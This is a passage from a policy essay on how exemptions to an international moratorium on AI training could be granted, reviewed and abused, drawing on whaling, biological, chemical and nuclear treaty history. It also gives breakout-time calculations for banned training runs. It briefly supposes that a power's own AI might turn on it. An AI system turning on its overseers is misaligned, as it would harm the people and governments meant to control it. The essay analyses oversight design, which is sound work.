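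Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version to the United Nations in June. Under his plan, no country could veto punishments, and the US would give up its bombs only after the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and destroyed first. It also objected to intrusive inspections and would not surrender its veto in an organisation where the US had most of the votes. It was building its own bomb, so it might not have accepted any plan that required it to stop. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

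Guerreschi leads a campaign for a US–China treaty inspired by the plan. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* names the plan and CERN as models for a laboratory that would need at least $15 billion to start.

A joint AI laboratory would face the same dispute about who goes first, because American companies would have to hand over their best models and methods, and China would have to open its data centres. The MIRI agreement keeps the American and Chinese vetoes that Baruch wanted to remove, which makes it easier to sign but harder to enforce.

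Kokotajlo sees more hope this time because even the leading power has something to gain from restraint. Its own AI might turn on it, which is very unlikely with its own nuclear weapons. This would change the negotiations only if that country's government believed the risk was real.

### Exemptions for armed forces

Governments may want to exempt their armed forces, either alongside a joint laboratory or instead of one. The EU's AI Act is a precedent, since it does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Neither draft treaty includes such an exemption.

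A military exemption would defeat much of the purpose of a moratorium. The US could not accept one for China without demanding the same, so both would run secret frontier programmes and each would fear that the other was ahead. Running at 40 percent of top speed, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, and a model trained for military use could still have general capabilities. A joint laboratory would also lose much of its appeal to governments that were already training stronger models of their own.

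Armies would resist inspection even without an exemption. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* lists the inspection of military-linked infrastructure among the questions a US–China bargain would have to settle. An army might accept a power meter outside a classified data centre, because the meter reveals nothing about what the computers are working on, but it would be much less willing to let a rival's inspectors re-run its prompts.

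One compromise would let armed forces run existing models at classified sites, with power meters and limits on traffic between chips. All training that needs approval would move to sites that inspectors can enter. This would require no exemption, though small amounts of training could still go undetected. An army that wanted to train a larger model for a narrow task, such as detecting submarines, would have to apply like anyone else and describe its data to its rivals. It would probably choose to go without the model or train it in secret.

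A joint laboratory would not remove this pressure. Members would share MAGIC's general-purpose systems, and the proposal has no rule against using them for war. The more capable those systems became, the more each army would want its own copy.

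## How were exemptions abused under earlier treaties?

An exemption for a protein model or a joint laboratory depends on a promise about what the work is for. Treaties on whaling, biological and chemical weapons, and nuclear technology include similar promises. Some governments used a permitted purpose as cover for a forbidden one. Others did things that the wording arguably allowed, though many other members thought it shouldn't.

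### Research permits for whaling

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, through which governments regulate the hunting of large whales, voted to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. The vote left in place an exemption in the commission's founding treaty, the *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (Centre for International Law, 1946). Article VIII lets any member government permit its own nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever numbers it "thinks fit". The same government decides what happens to the proceeds and punishes any breach by its own ships. From 1979 a committee of scientists reviewed permits in advance, but it could only comment on them.

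Japan made little use of the clause before the moratorium. WWF's *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures* puts its catch under research permits at 840 whales over 31 years, or about 27 a year. The figures in the International Whaling Commission's *Total catches* add up to 17,637 whales between 1987 and 2019, or about 550 a year. Roughly two thirds of these came from the Antarctic.

Japan first tried to avoid the whaling moratorium by objecting to it, since a member that objects to a new rule in time is not bound by it. Norway kept its objection and still openly hunts whales commercially, taking 581 minke whales in 2022. Japan withdrew its objection in 1986, which Australia later attributed to the threat of American trade sanctions. Japan began its research whaling in the Antarctic in the first season when it was bound by the moratorium.

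Australia sued Japan in 2010, arguing that its research program was commercial whaling in disguise. The International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) records both sides' arguments. Australia quoted a Japanese official who had said in 1983 that the government's goal was "to ensure that our whaling can continue in some form or another". Japan replied that Australia had taken such statements out of context. It argued that the moratorium had been adopted because good data on whale stocks were lacking, so it made sense to start collecting data as soon as possible.

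The case concerned Japan's second Antarctic programme, JARPA II. Its plan called for about 850 minke whales a season, roughly twice as many as the first programme, plus 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Japan started it in November 2005, before the commission's scientists had finished reviewing the first programme, so 63 of them declined to help review the new plan.

The judges first held that a government can refuse a permit or attach conditions to it, but that whether killing whales is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". They did not define scientific research, and they accepted that JARPA II could broadly be called research. They then asked whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable given its stated aims. This let them compare the programme with its own plan rather than guess at Japan's motives.

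Japan had killed no humpbacks, very few fin whales and on average about 450 minke whales a season, yet it had never changed its aims or targets. By its own calculations, the planned samples of fin whales and humpbacks were too small to provide the information it needed. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from seven and two whales and did not address the programme's aims. The judges also held that a government may sell the meat to pay for research, but may not raise money by killing more whales than the research needs. By twelve votes to four, they ruled that the permits fell outside Article VIII and ordered Japan to revoke them.

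Japan regretted the ruling but promised to abide by it, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). It caught no whales in the Antarctic the following season, then returned with a new research programme and killed 333 to 335 whales a season for four years. It could do this because the court's order covered only the earlier programme, JARPA II. In October 2015 Japan also excluded disputes about the living resources of the sea from the court's jurisdiction, which made a second lawsuit much harder.

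In December 2018 Japan announced that it would leave the whaling convention, as any member can with about six months' notice. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2018) complained that some members cared only about protecting whales, and that the commission had never properly considered changing the moratorium, although it had a duty to do so by 1990. Since July 2019 Japan has hunted commercially in its own waters and stayed out of the Antarctic. Its catch fell to 270 whales in 2022, from 640 in 2018 and the Antarctic season that followed. Hakai Magazine reports that Japan added fin whales to its commercial hunt in 2024.

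The whaling moratorium has survived. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Kessler, 2026) reports that a proposal from Antigua and Barbuda for a path back to commercial whaling failed at the commission's latest meeting. The exemption did limited damage partly because catching a few hundred whales a year made little difference to the stocks, which Australia did not dispute. A moratorium on AI training has less room for error, because a single unlawful model might be enough to cause the harm the moratorium is supposed to prevent.

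### Biological weapons and Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*. Doctors need dangerous germs to develop vaccines, so Article I bans germs and toxins only of types and in quantities that "have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", according to the text published by the non-profit NTI.

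The convention contains no figures for these quantities, so each government judges its own stocks. It also has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official documents of the Biological Weapons Convention. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat did some civilian work, but its main task was developing weapons from anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, who emigrated to the US in 1992, said it had employed more than 30,000 people. One of its plants, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten months in wartime.

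The civilian cover was plausible because weapons programs and civilian work use largely the same equipment. Anthrax for a weapon is grown in the same kind of tank as vaccines or pesticides, and a laboratory needs the live germ to test a vaccine. Outsiders who saw only the buildings could not easily tell what they were for.

The most visible clue came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory into the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The laboratory was not part of Biopreparat. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent Western scientists found this plausible for years. Firm evidence about Biopreparat reached the West only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. American and British experts visited four of its sites in January 1991. Their hosts told them the work was defensive,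 but the experts left convinced it was not.

President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it to end. Russia agreed with the US and Britain to exchange visits, but the visits stopped within a few years. The military laboratories never opened to foreign inspectors, and nobody punished Russia. The convention's members spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the US rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and company secrets.

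The same year, The New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to learn how well it worked. American officials considered this protective research. Some arms-control experts thought it broke the convention, whose exemption for peaceful purposes covers germs and toxins but not devices designed to deliver them as weapons. The case is much less serious than Biopreparat, since the US tested the device with harmless substances and was not building an arsenal. But the US had also decided for itself that its work was protective, and had kept it secret.

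### India's reactor

Canada gave India a research reactor, later called CIRUS, under a 1956 agreement that did not provide for international inspections. India promised to use the reactor and anything it produced for peaceful purposes only, and made a similar promise to the US, which supplied heavy water to run it. On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device under the desert at Pokhran, using plutonium from the reactor.

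India called its 1974 nuclear test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The idea was more respectable then than it sounds now, because the US and the Soviet Union had both tested nuclear explosives for digging canals and releasing natural gas. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also promised its members a share in the benefits of such explosions. But a device for digging canals works the same way as a bomb, so the only difference was what India said it was for. Canada had warned India in 1971 that it would not regard any nuclear explosion as peaceful. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had led the project, said publicly that the device had been a bomb.

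The dispute over India's 1974 nuclear test was about its earlier promises to Canada and the US of peaceful use, which did not define "peaceful". The test did not break the Non-Proliferation Treaty because India had never joined it. Canada stopped its nuclear cooperation with India. The main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on common conditions for sales, which ruled out using exports for any nuclear explosive. India tested weapons openly in 1998. Ten years later the group exempted India, allowing exports to its civilian programme even though it was still outside the treaty.

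### Iran and the right to peaceful nuclear energy

Iran joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article IV recognises the "inalienable right" of all members to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as they respect the ban on weapons. Members without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting nuclear material. The treaty does not explicitly grant a right to enrich uranium or ban it. Iran argues that the right to peaceful energy includes enrichment, but the US has long disputed this.

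Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the kind that splits easily. Most power stations use fuel with 3 to 5 percent, while weapons usually use about 90 percent, and the same centrifuges can produce both. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed an enrichment plant at Natanz that Iran had not declared. Inspectors then found that Iran had failed to report nuclear material and experiments for many years. The IAEA's board ruled in 2005 that these failures broke Iran's inspection agreement, whether or not its enrichment was peaceful, and the Security Council imposed sanctions the next year.

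A 2015 deal largely replaced the argument about purpose with numerical limits. It barred Iran for fifteen years from enriching uranium above 3.67 percent or keeping more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to these limits, but the US left the deal in 2018. From 2019 Iran openly exceeded the limits, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 percent. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms at that level, according to the IAEA. The IAEA's board again found Iran in breach of its obligations, and within two weeks Israel and the US had bombed its nuclear sites.

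### Gas in a Moscow theatre

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows toxic chemicals for several purposes, if the types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. One is "law enforcement including domestic riot control". The convention bans riot control agents as a method of warfare and defines them as chemicals, such as tear gas, whose effects wear off soon after exposure, but it does not define law enforcement.

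In October 2002 Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. After three days, Russian forces pumped a sedating aerosol into the ventilation system and stormed the building. They killed all the militants, but about 130 hostages died, most of them from the gas. Doctors had not been told what it was. Russia's health minister later described it as a derivative of fentanyl, a strong opioid, and a British laboratory found traces of two such drugs in samples from survivors.

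Russia could argue that ending a siege in its own capital was law enforcement. On one reading of the convention, police may use any toxic chemical if the type and quantity suit the purpose. On a stricter reading, the only toxic chemicals allowed for law enforcement are riot control agents and the drugs used in lethal injections, which rules out using an opioid that can stop a person's breathing to end a siege. No government formally challenged Russia under the convention. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2011 that the decision to use the gas had not violated the right to life, but that the poor planning of the rescue and medical care had. It ordered Russia to pay compensation.

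Many governments worried that the exemption would let armies develop such drugs and call it police work. In 2021 the convention's members voted 85 to 10 that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement. The decision clarified the rule 19 years after the siege, but it did not amend the treaty. The countries that voted against it, including Russia and China, are the most likely to dispute it.

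### Broken rules and loose ones

Biopreparat was an outright violation, because no reasonable reading of "peaceful" covers tonnes of anthrax for weapons. The Soviet government knew it was breaking the rule and hid the work, so better wording would not have stopped it. Inspections might have stopped it, or at least made it harder and more expensive.

In the Moscow siege, everybody knew that Russia had used a gas, and the dispute was about whether the Chemical Weapons Convention allowed it. Inspectors could have identified the drug sooner, but only a clearer definition would have settled whether the police could use it.

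The other cases are mixed. Japan reported its catches and relied on a clause that gave it wide discretion, until a court found that it had gone too far. Canada understood India's promise to rule out what India did, but India read the promise as allowing it. Iran broke its reporting duties, but its claim to a right to enrich uranium remained a matter of interpretation.

| Exemption | Who decided what qualified | Test | Inspection | Penalty |
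|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research whaling | Each government, until the 2014 judgment | Purpose | None; scientists could comment | Japan had to revoke its permits |
| Germs for peaceful use | Each government | Purpose, and quantity without figures | None | None |
| India's reactor | India | Purpose | None | Loss of Canadian cooperation |
| Iran's enrichment | Iran at first, then the IAEA and Security Council | Purpose, with numerical limits from 2015 | Yes, but undeclared sites escaped it at first | Sanctions, later air strikes |
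| Chemicals for law enforcement | Each government, until the 2021 vote | Purpose, and quantity without figures | None of police use | None under the convention |

In all five cases, the country that wanted to use the exemption first decided what it covered. Outside decisions came late. The court ruled on Japan's research whaling 27 years after it began, when Japan had already killed more than 14,000 whales under research permits. Outside decisions also had less effect when the losing country could start a new programme or leave the treaty.

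Most of the arguments were over tests of purpose, because plutonium, centrifuges and fermentation tanks all have peaceful uses. Numerical tests worked better. The judges in the whaling case made progress by asking how many whales the research needed, and the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal left little doubt about when Iran was exceeding them. But numerical limits only make violations obvious, and they did not stop Iran from enriching more uranium after the US left the deal.

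Penalties depended heavily on who had broken the rules. Iran faced sanctions and bombing, while the Soviet Union and Russia, which held a Security Council veto, faced no comparable penalty for a far larger weapons programme.

### How much five cases can prove

These five cases provide little evidence of how often governments abuse exemptions, because they are famous for going wrong and being discovered. Many countries run reactors under similar promises and have never diverted plutonium, as far as anyone knows, but few people write histories of them. Even the whaling moratorium has a less controversial exemption, which lets indigenous communities hunt for food under limits that the commission itself sets. Alaskan hunters took 68 whales this way in 2022.

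Some abuses may also remain undiscovered. Without Pasechnik and Alibek, the biological exemption might have looked much safer than it was. Abuses are hardest to detect under treaties with no inspections, so a clean record under such a treaty is weak evidence that members obeyed it.

It is also hard to know what would have happened without the exemptions. Japan might have kept its objection and hunted commercially from the start, or left the commission thirty years earlier. Perhaps it stayed only because of the research clause. Because weak features tended to occur together, five cases are not enough to tell which of them mattered most. The Soviet programme, for example, had no outside judge, no numerical limit, no inspectors and little prospect of a penalty.

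### The same features in AI proposals

Under the draft MIRI agreement, no country could approve its own exemption, and inspectors would be on site. The draft therefore avoids the most common weakness of earlier treaties, and in these respects it is closer to the 2015 deal with Iran than to the whaling convention.

Its exemption clause, however, exempts activities based on their purpose and sets no FLOP limit for them. Article VIII of the whaling convention worked the same way, since a research permit lifted the catch limit of zero without setting another. "Activities deemed safe" is at least as vague as "scientific research", although an international official, rather than the applicant's own government, would interpret it.

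The penalty for cheating is less certain. The threat of enforcement would be most credible against smaller countries, since neither the US nor China could easily punish the other. A government could also withdraw, as Japan did, and keep the chips and the knowledge from its exempt runs.

PauseAI's ban depends on whether a model is general or narrow, so it would invite the same kind of dispute as the terms "peaceful" and "law enforcement". Lifland and colleagues propose shares of computing, which rely more on numbers. They would also require companies to publish most of their safety research, so outsiders could compare it with the computing used, much as the judges compared the 3,600 whales killed with the two papers published.

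Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait has the weakest safeguards of the arrangements now in use, because the company itself decides what counts as safety and security work and faces no legal penalty if it is wrong.

A military exemption like the one in the EU's AI Act would be the most dangerous exemption to copy into a moratorium. Each government would decide for itself which models were for defence, with no limit on their size, and secrecy would keep inspectors out. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, operated under the same conditions for more than fifteen years.

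## How should exemptions be granted and reviewed?

In the worst of those cases, a government approved its own exemption and kept the work secret. Other regimes make countries apply for a fixed exempt amount or set the amount in the treaty. Two of these regimes, for pesticides and for chemical weapons, have run for decades. In a shorter American pause on virus research, the government stopped the research first and settled the exceptions afterwards.

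### Pesticide exemptions under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It allows exemptions for "essential uses", which for years included the propellants in asthma inhalers, and for "critical uses" of methyl bromide, a gas farmers use to kill pests in soil. Developed countries had to stop producing and importing methyl bromide by 2005, except for critical uses and a few uses the phase-out never covered.

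An American strawberry grower who wants an exemption applies to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose *Critical Use Exemption Information* sets out the steps. The US government reviews the applications and nominates the uses it supports. Experts working for the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel then check each nomination against criteria that the member countries agreed in 1997. The criteria require that losing the chemical would cause a significant market disruption and that no feasible alternative exists. Users must have cut their use as far as they can, existing stocks must be too small to meet the need, and somebody must be working on a replacement.

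The panel publishes its findings, as in *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024). The findings don't bind anyone, although *Decision XXXVI/8*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), states that all parties "should strive to respect" them. The parties then approve a number of tonnes for a given year, and the EPA issues a rule that lets companies produce that much. A round takes up to three years. In an emergency, a country can use up to 20 tonnes and justify it afterwards.

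Each approval covers only a year or two, as UNEP's list of decisions shows, so an exemption lapses unless somebody argues for it again. The first approvals were large. According to Down To Earth (2004), the parties agreed to more than 12,500 tonnes for 2005 in March 2004 and added more later that year, which brought the total to about 16,000 tonnes. The US received well over half of this. Its approved amounts then fell every year:

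| Year | Tonnes approved for the US | Share of 1991 use |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,550 | 37% |
| 2006 | 8,080 | 32% |
| 2007 | 6,750 | 26% |
| 2008 | 5,360 | 21% |
| 2009 | 4,260 | 17% |
| 2010 | 3,230 | 13% |
| 2011 | 2,060 | 8% |
| 2012 | 1,020 | 4% |
| 2013 | 560 | 2% |

The last American exemption, in 2016, was for about 235 tonnes. By 2025 only one country still had an exemption, and UNEP records that that country has accounted for what it used.

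The procedure doesn't fully explain why exempted use fell almost to nothing, because farmers also found better substitutes over those years. But a comparison with the use of methyl bromide for quarantine, such as fumigating timber before export, suggests that the procedure mattered. The phase-out never covered quarantine use, so nobody has to apply for it, and it has stayed at roughly 10,000 tonnes a year for most of the past two decades. It is the equivalent of a permitted activity under a moratorium. Quarantine may also be harder to do without the chemical, but users haven't had to show that every year.

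### Quantity limits on chemical weapons agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves less to case-by-case judgement. Its Schedule 1 lists the most dangerous chemicals, including sarin, mustard gas and ricin. A country may make and hold them only for research, medicine, drug development or protection against chemical weapons, and may never have more than one tonne in total. Whatever purpose a country gives, this limit rules out a chemical arsenal like the one Russia once had, which held about 40,000 tonnes.

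The convention also limits where countries can make these chemicals. Each country may have one small-scale plant, with no reaction vessel larger than 100 litres, and one other site that makes up to 10 kilograms a year for protective work. Further sites can each make up to 10 kilograms a year for research or medicine. The government must declare all of these sites, and international inspectors visit them. It doesn't have to declare laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine.

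These numbers leave little room for argument, but they can be wrong. Countries originally had to give 30 days' notice before sending any Schedule 1 chemical abroad, including saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that laboratories need in tiny amounts to test whether seafood is safe to eat. In 1999 the members changed the rule to allow same-day notice for saxitoxin shipments of up to 5 milligrams for medical and diagnostic use.

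A moratorium could similarly set a yearly cap on exempt training for each country. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, would allow three runs like the protein laboratory's, and the government would have to choose among its applicants. However, the cap on each run matters more than the cap on the total, because a single model, unlike a tonne of nerve agent, can be copied without limit.

### The pause on risky virus research

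In October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, the US stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The U.S. Government's announcement (2014) allowed an exception if the head of the funding agency found the research "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". The government aimed to have a permanent policy in less than a year.

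*Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014), a notice from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), explains how the agency handled funding applications during the pause. Scientists could still apply, and proposing risky experiments did not lower their scores. Officials then checked whether the pause covered the work and, if it did, whether the scientists could use the money for safer work.

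The pause stopped 21 projects, and 10 of them later received funding through exceptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The other 11 had to wait for the new policy, which took more than three years instead of one.

Seven of the exceptions came within two months, five of them for adapting the MERS virus to mice so that scientists could test drugs and vaccines. KASU's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014) reports the scientists' argument that their changes would make the virus worse for mice but probably not for people. This convinced Thomas Inglesby, a prominent critic of earlier bird flu experiments. It is a good argument, but it has little to do with urgency. The exceptions corrected a pause that had been defined too broadly. A FLOP limit that catches protein models would probably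 lead to many similar exemption applications.

Ron Fouchier, whose bird flu experiments had started much of the controversy, asked the government for a clearer definition instead of applying for an exception. He doubted that anyone could quantify the risks and benefits, and expected the outcome to be "a judgment call by someone, somewhere".

The policy that ended the pause in December 2017 set eight criteria and required a review above the level of the funding agency. *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota, describes two objections that apply equally to AI. One criterion required that no safer method could answer the same question. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch pointed out that applicants can always meet it by asking a narrow enough question, such as whether one particular strain could evolve to spread between ferrets. Only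 the dangerous experiment can answer that, but the answer isn't very useful. An AI company could similarly claim that only a very large model can show what very large models do. Inglesby objected that the policy did not explain how reviewers would weigh risks against benefits, and wanted the agencies to publish their experience with the policy.

The US has since become stricter. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that some research should not happen "in any circumstance". It ends federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, and a government board will review doubtful proposals, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports. Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control, thinks the wording is so unclear that reviewers could be too lenient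 or too strict. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment.

### How the MIRI agreement would decide

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Director-General would grant exemptions, which the US and China could veto. These two countries, the first members of the agreement's Executive Council, would also appoint the Director-General for four years, renewable once. Because the council acts by consensus, neither country could dismiss the Director-General alone, but either could refuse a second term. This gives the Director-General a reason to avoid displeasing them.

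An exempt run would still need written approval from the American and Chinese inspectors, because the clause does not waive it. Each country could therefore stop a run either by vetoing the exemption or by having its inspector refuse to sign. The inspectors could even argue that the "presumption of approval" for medium-sized runs does not bind them, because it comes from the technical body.

The exemption clause has no safety test, but one could be based on the draft's rule for sales of chip-making equipment. Under that rule, the council must judge sales by the risk that the buyer will divert the equipment or leave the agreement. A similar rule for exemptions might have the council consider the risk that a model gains general abilities, or that its developer uses the chips for something else.

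Exemptions also have no expiry date. A conference of all member countries would review the agreement every three years, but it would not have to review individual exemptions. The technical body may test models trained "within the limits" of the training article, but it is unclear whether this includes models that exceeded the limit with permission. The general promise of oversight for exempt runs probably covers testing them, though a treaty should make this explicit.

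No one has to publish the exemption decisions. The Director-General may release information to reduce the risk of human extinction, but publishing a decision about a routine protein model would hardly meet that standard. The US and China would see everything, because the technical body must pass all the information it receives to both. Other members might never find out which companies had exemptions, or why their own applications had failed.

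A company denied an exemption could not appeal, but its government could raise a concern under the article on disputes. The country it complains about would have to reply within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If this didn't settle the dispute, it would go to the Executive Council, where the country that cast the veto could block any remedy.

### What else a veto could be used for

Neither country would have to give a reason for a veto or meet a deadline for using it. The US could block a Chinese drug model to protect American drug companies, and China could hold up every European application until the EU dropped a tariff. Inspectors would also see an applicant's code and data before deciding, and could remember good ideas even though they could not take copies.

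The US and China could at least retaliate against each other, which might keep both reasonable but might also lead them to approve each other's doubtful projects. Smaller countries would have nothing to retaliate with. Scher and colleagues defend giving so much power to two governments by arguing that no agreement can work without them and that an agreement is easier to adapt when few parties have to consent.

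Countries could keep the veto, subject to conditions. A country might have to use it within 60 days and give a written reason related to safety or verification. The country could still invent a reason, but a published assessment by independent experts would make a bad one easier to recognise. The Montreal Protocol relies on published expert assessments in much the same way.

### One application, from filing to expiry

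Suppose a Swiss laboratory wants to train a protein model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit. It has 2,000 H100s, which could finish the training in about six weeks at 40 percent of their top speed. Suppose also that the parties have filled the gaps in the draft with rules from the older regimes.

In January the laboratory sends the Swiss government its code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP it needs. It includes results from smaller models to show why 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough. Switzerland supports the application and nominates it, as the US does for its strawberry growers.

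A panel of biologists and AI researchers, which the draft does not provide for, then spends three months reviewing the file. The panel compares samples of the data with known proteins to check for disguised text, and it also looks for material on dangerous viruses. It recommends approving one run at one site, using at most 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That limit leaves room for the steps the laboratory will have to repeat after hardware failures. The panel publishes its reasons but not the data.

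The Director-General grants the exemption in May, and no one vetoes it within the 60 days allowed. The two inspectors arrive in August. They find that the laboratory uses a training method that isn't on the approved list, so the laboratory has to wait while the technical body considers adding the method. Both inspectors sign in September.

During the run, the laboratory gives partly trained copies of the model to the technical body, which tests whether they are gaining general abilities. The laboratory can make only the small changes that the technical body approved beforehand. The laboratory finishes the run in early November and reports that it used 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It can't save the rest of its allowance for another project.

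The model will still exist after the exemption expires at the end of December, unlike methyl bromide, which is gone once a farmer has used it and leaves nothing to control. A model can run for decades, and if the laboratory published its parameters, anyone could train it further. Any conditions on who may hold the model would therefore have to outlast the exemption. The laboratory could update the model with up to 10²³ FLOP, about a thirtieth of the original run, but would have to apply again for anything larger.

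All this takes most of a year, and by then the laboratory may no longer need the exemption. If the computing needed to train protein models fell threefold each year, as it has for language models, the laboratory could wait a year and train an equally good model within the ordinary limit. A procedure that took three years, like some rounds for methyl bromide, would be useful only for much larger runs and would be far too slow in a pandemic. The draft has no fast route for emergencies, whereas the Montreal Protocol and the virus research pause both had one.

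### How many mistakes to accept

Reviewers will make mistakes under any procedure, and they can make two kinds. Suppose that 200 applications arrive each year and 5 percent are dangerous, perhaps because they hide a general-purpose model. If reviewers judge 10 percent of each group wrongly, then each year

dangerous runs approved: 200 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 1

harmless runs refused: 200 × 0.95 × 0.10 = 19

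The reviewers would also correctly refuse nine dangerous runs, for a total of 28 refusals. Two thirds of those refusals would be wrong, even though the reviewers are right nine times out of ten. Applicants would correctly complain that most refusals are unjustified.

The obvious response to a dangerous approval is to demand more proof of safety. Suppose that reviewers give every application a risk score and refuse those above a cut-off. If the scores of dangerous and harmless applications follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, lowering the cut-off has these effects:

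| Dangerous applications that get through | Dangerous runs approved per year | Harmless runs refused per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 8 |
| 10% | 1 | 19 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 34 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 77 |

As reviewers reduce the share of dangerous runs they approve, they must refuse more harmless runs for each additional dangerous one they stop. Cutting that share from 20 to 10 percent means refusing 11 more harmless runs for each dangerous one stopped, and cutting it from 5 to 1 percent means refusing about 108. At 1 percent, reviewers would still approve a dangerous run about once every ten years, and they would refuse two fifths of the harmless ones.

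Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm a dangerous run could do. An unnecessary tonne of methyl bromide slightly damages the ozone layer, which can recover. But if a single model could cause a catastrophe, preventing it might justify losing even 108 medical models. A low cap on the size of exempt runs makes this choice easier, because a company that fooled the reviewers could train only a smaller model.

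Better evidence helps more than a stricter cut-off. If inspections and tests halved both error rates to 5 percent, reviewers would approve one dangerous run every two years and refuse 9 or 10 harmless ones a year. An independent second review also helps. If two teams with 10 percent error rates both had to approve each run, they would let through one dangerous run every ten years and refuse 36 harmless ones a year, less than half as many as under the strictest cut-off in the table. The American and Chinese inspectors would provide only part of this benefit, because they would read the same files and the same deception could fool both.

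A political veto would block harmless and dangerous runs at the same rate. If one country vetoed a fifth of all approved runs for reasons unrelated to safety, 34 more harmless projects would be blocked each year, while dangerous approvals would fall only from 1 to 0.8 a year on average.

Appeals have the opposite effect, letting through more projects, both harmless and dangerous. If every refused applicant could have a fresh review with the same error rates, about 17 of the 19 harmless projects would be approved the second time. On average, so would 0.9 of the nine dangerous ones, which would nearly double the number of dangerous approvals. A company that could reapply as often as it liked would eventually get almost anything approved. Refused applicants should therefore have to bring new evidence or a changed design, and the second panel should see why the first one refused.

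## How quickly could permitted computing power be turned to banned training?

Even if reviewers decided every exemption application correctly, a moratorium would leave a large risk. Companies would keep hundreds of thousands of chips to serve their customers, and a government breaking or leaving the agreement could order them to switch those chips to training.

Breakout time is how long a party would need to finish a banned model after it starts breaking the rules. The term comes from nuclear arms control. The negotiators of the 2015 deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb, so that other governments would have time to react.

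### From chips to days

Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second during training. That is half its top speed in a fast 8-bit number format, and they call the assumption realistic but optimistic. At 40 percent of top speed in the older 16-bit format, every run would take two and a half times as long. The calculation is simple:

time in seconds = FLOP in the run ÷ (number of chips × 10¹⁵)

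The table gives the results for the point where the MIRI agreement starts to require approval (10²² FLOP), the agreement's limit (10²⁴ FLOP) and a run the size of Grok 4's (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP). The last row is for the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

| H100-equivalents | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 week | 2 years | 990 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | 160 years |
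| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 16 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 19 months |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | Under 3 hours | 58 days |
| 1.7 million | 6 seconds | 10 minutes | 3.4 days |

These times assume that the chips have fast enough links to train together. Chips that serve customers can work in separate groups, often in different cities, so the last row is more of a theoretical minimum than a forecast. The table also leaves out the time needed to prepare data and code, though a government that planned its breakout could do much of that in advance.

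Passing 10²⁴ FLOP would break the agreement but would not necessarily be dangerous, since companies had already trained dozens of larger models by mid-2025. The last column is a better guide to how soon a violator could have a new frontier model. But MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence would take. The true breakout time could be much shorter or longer than 58 days.

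### How fast the response must be

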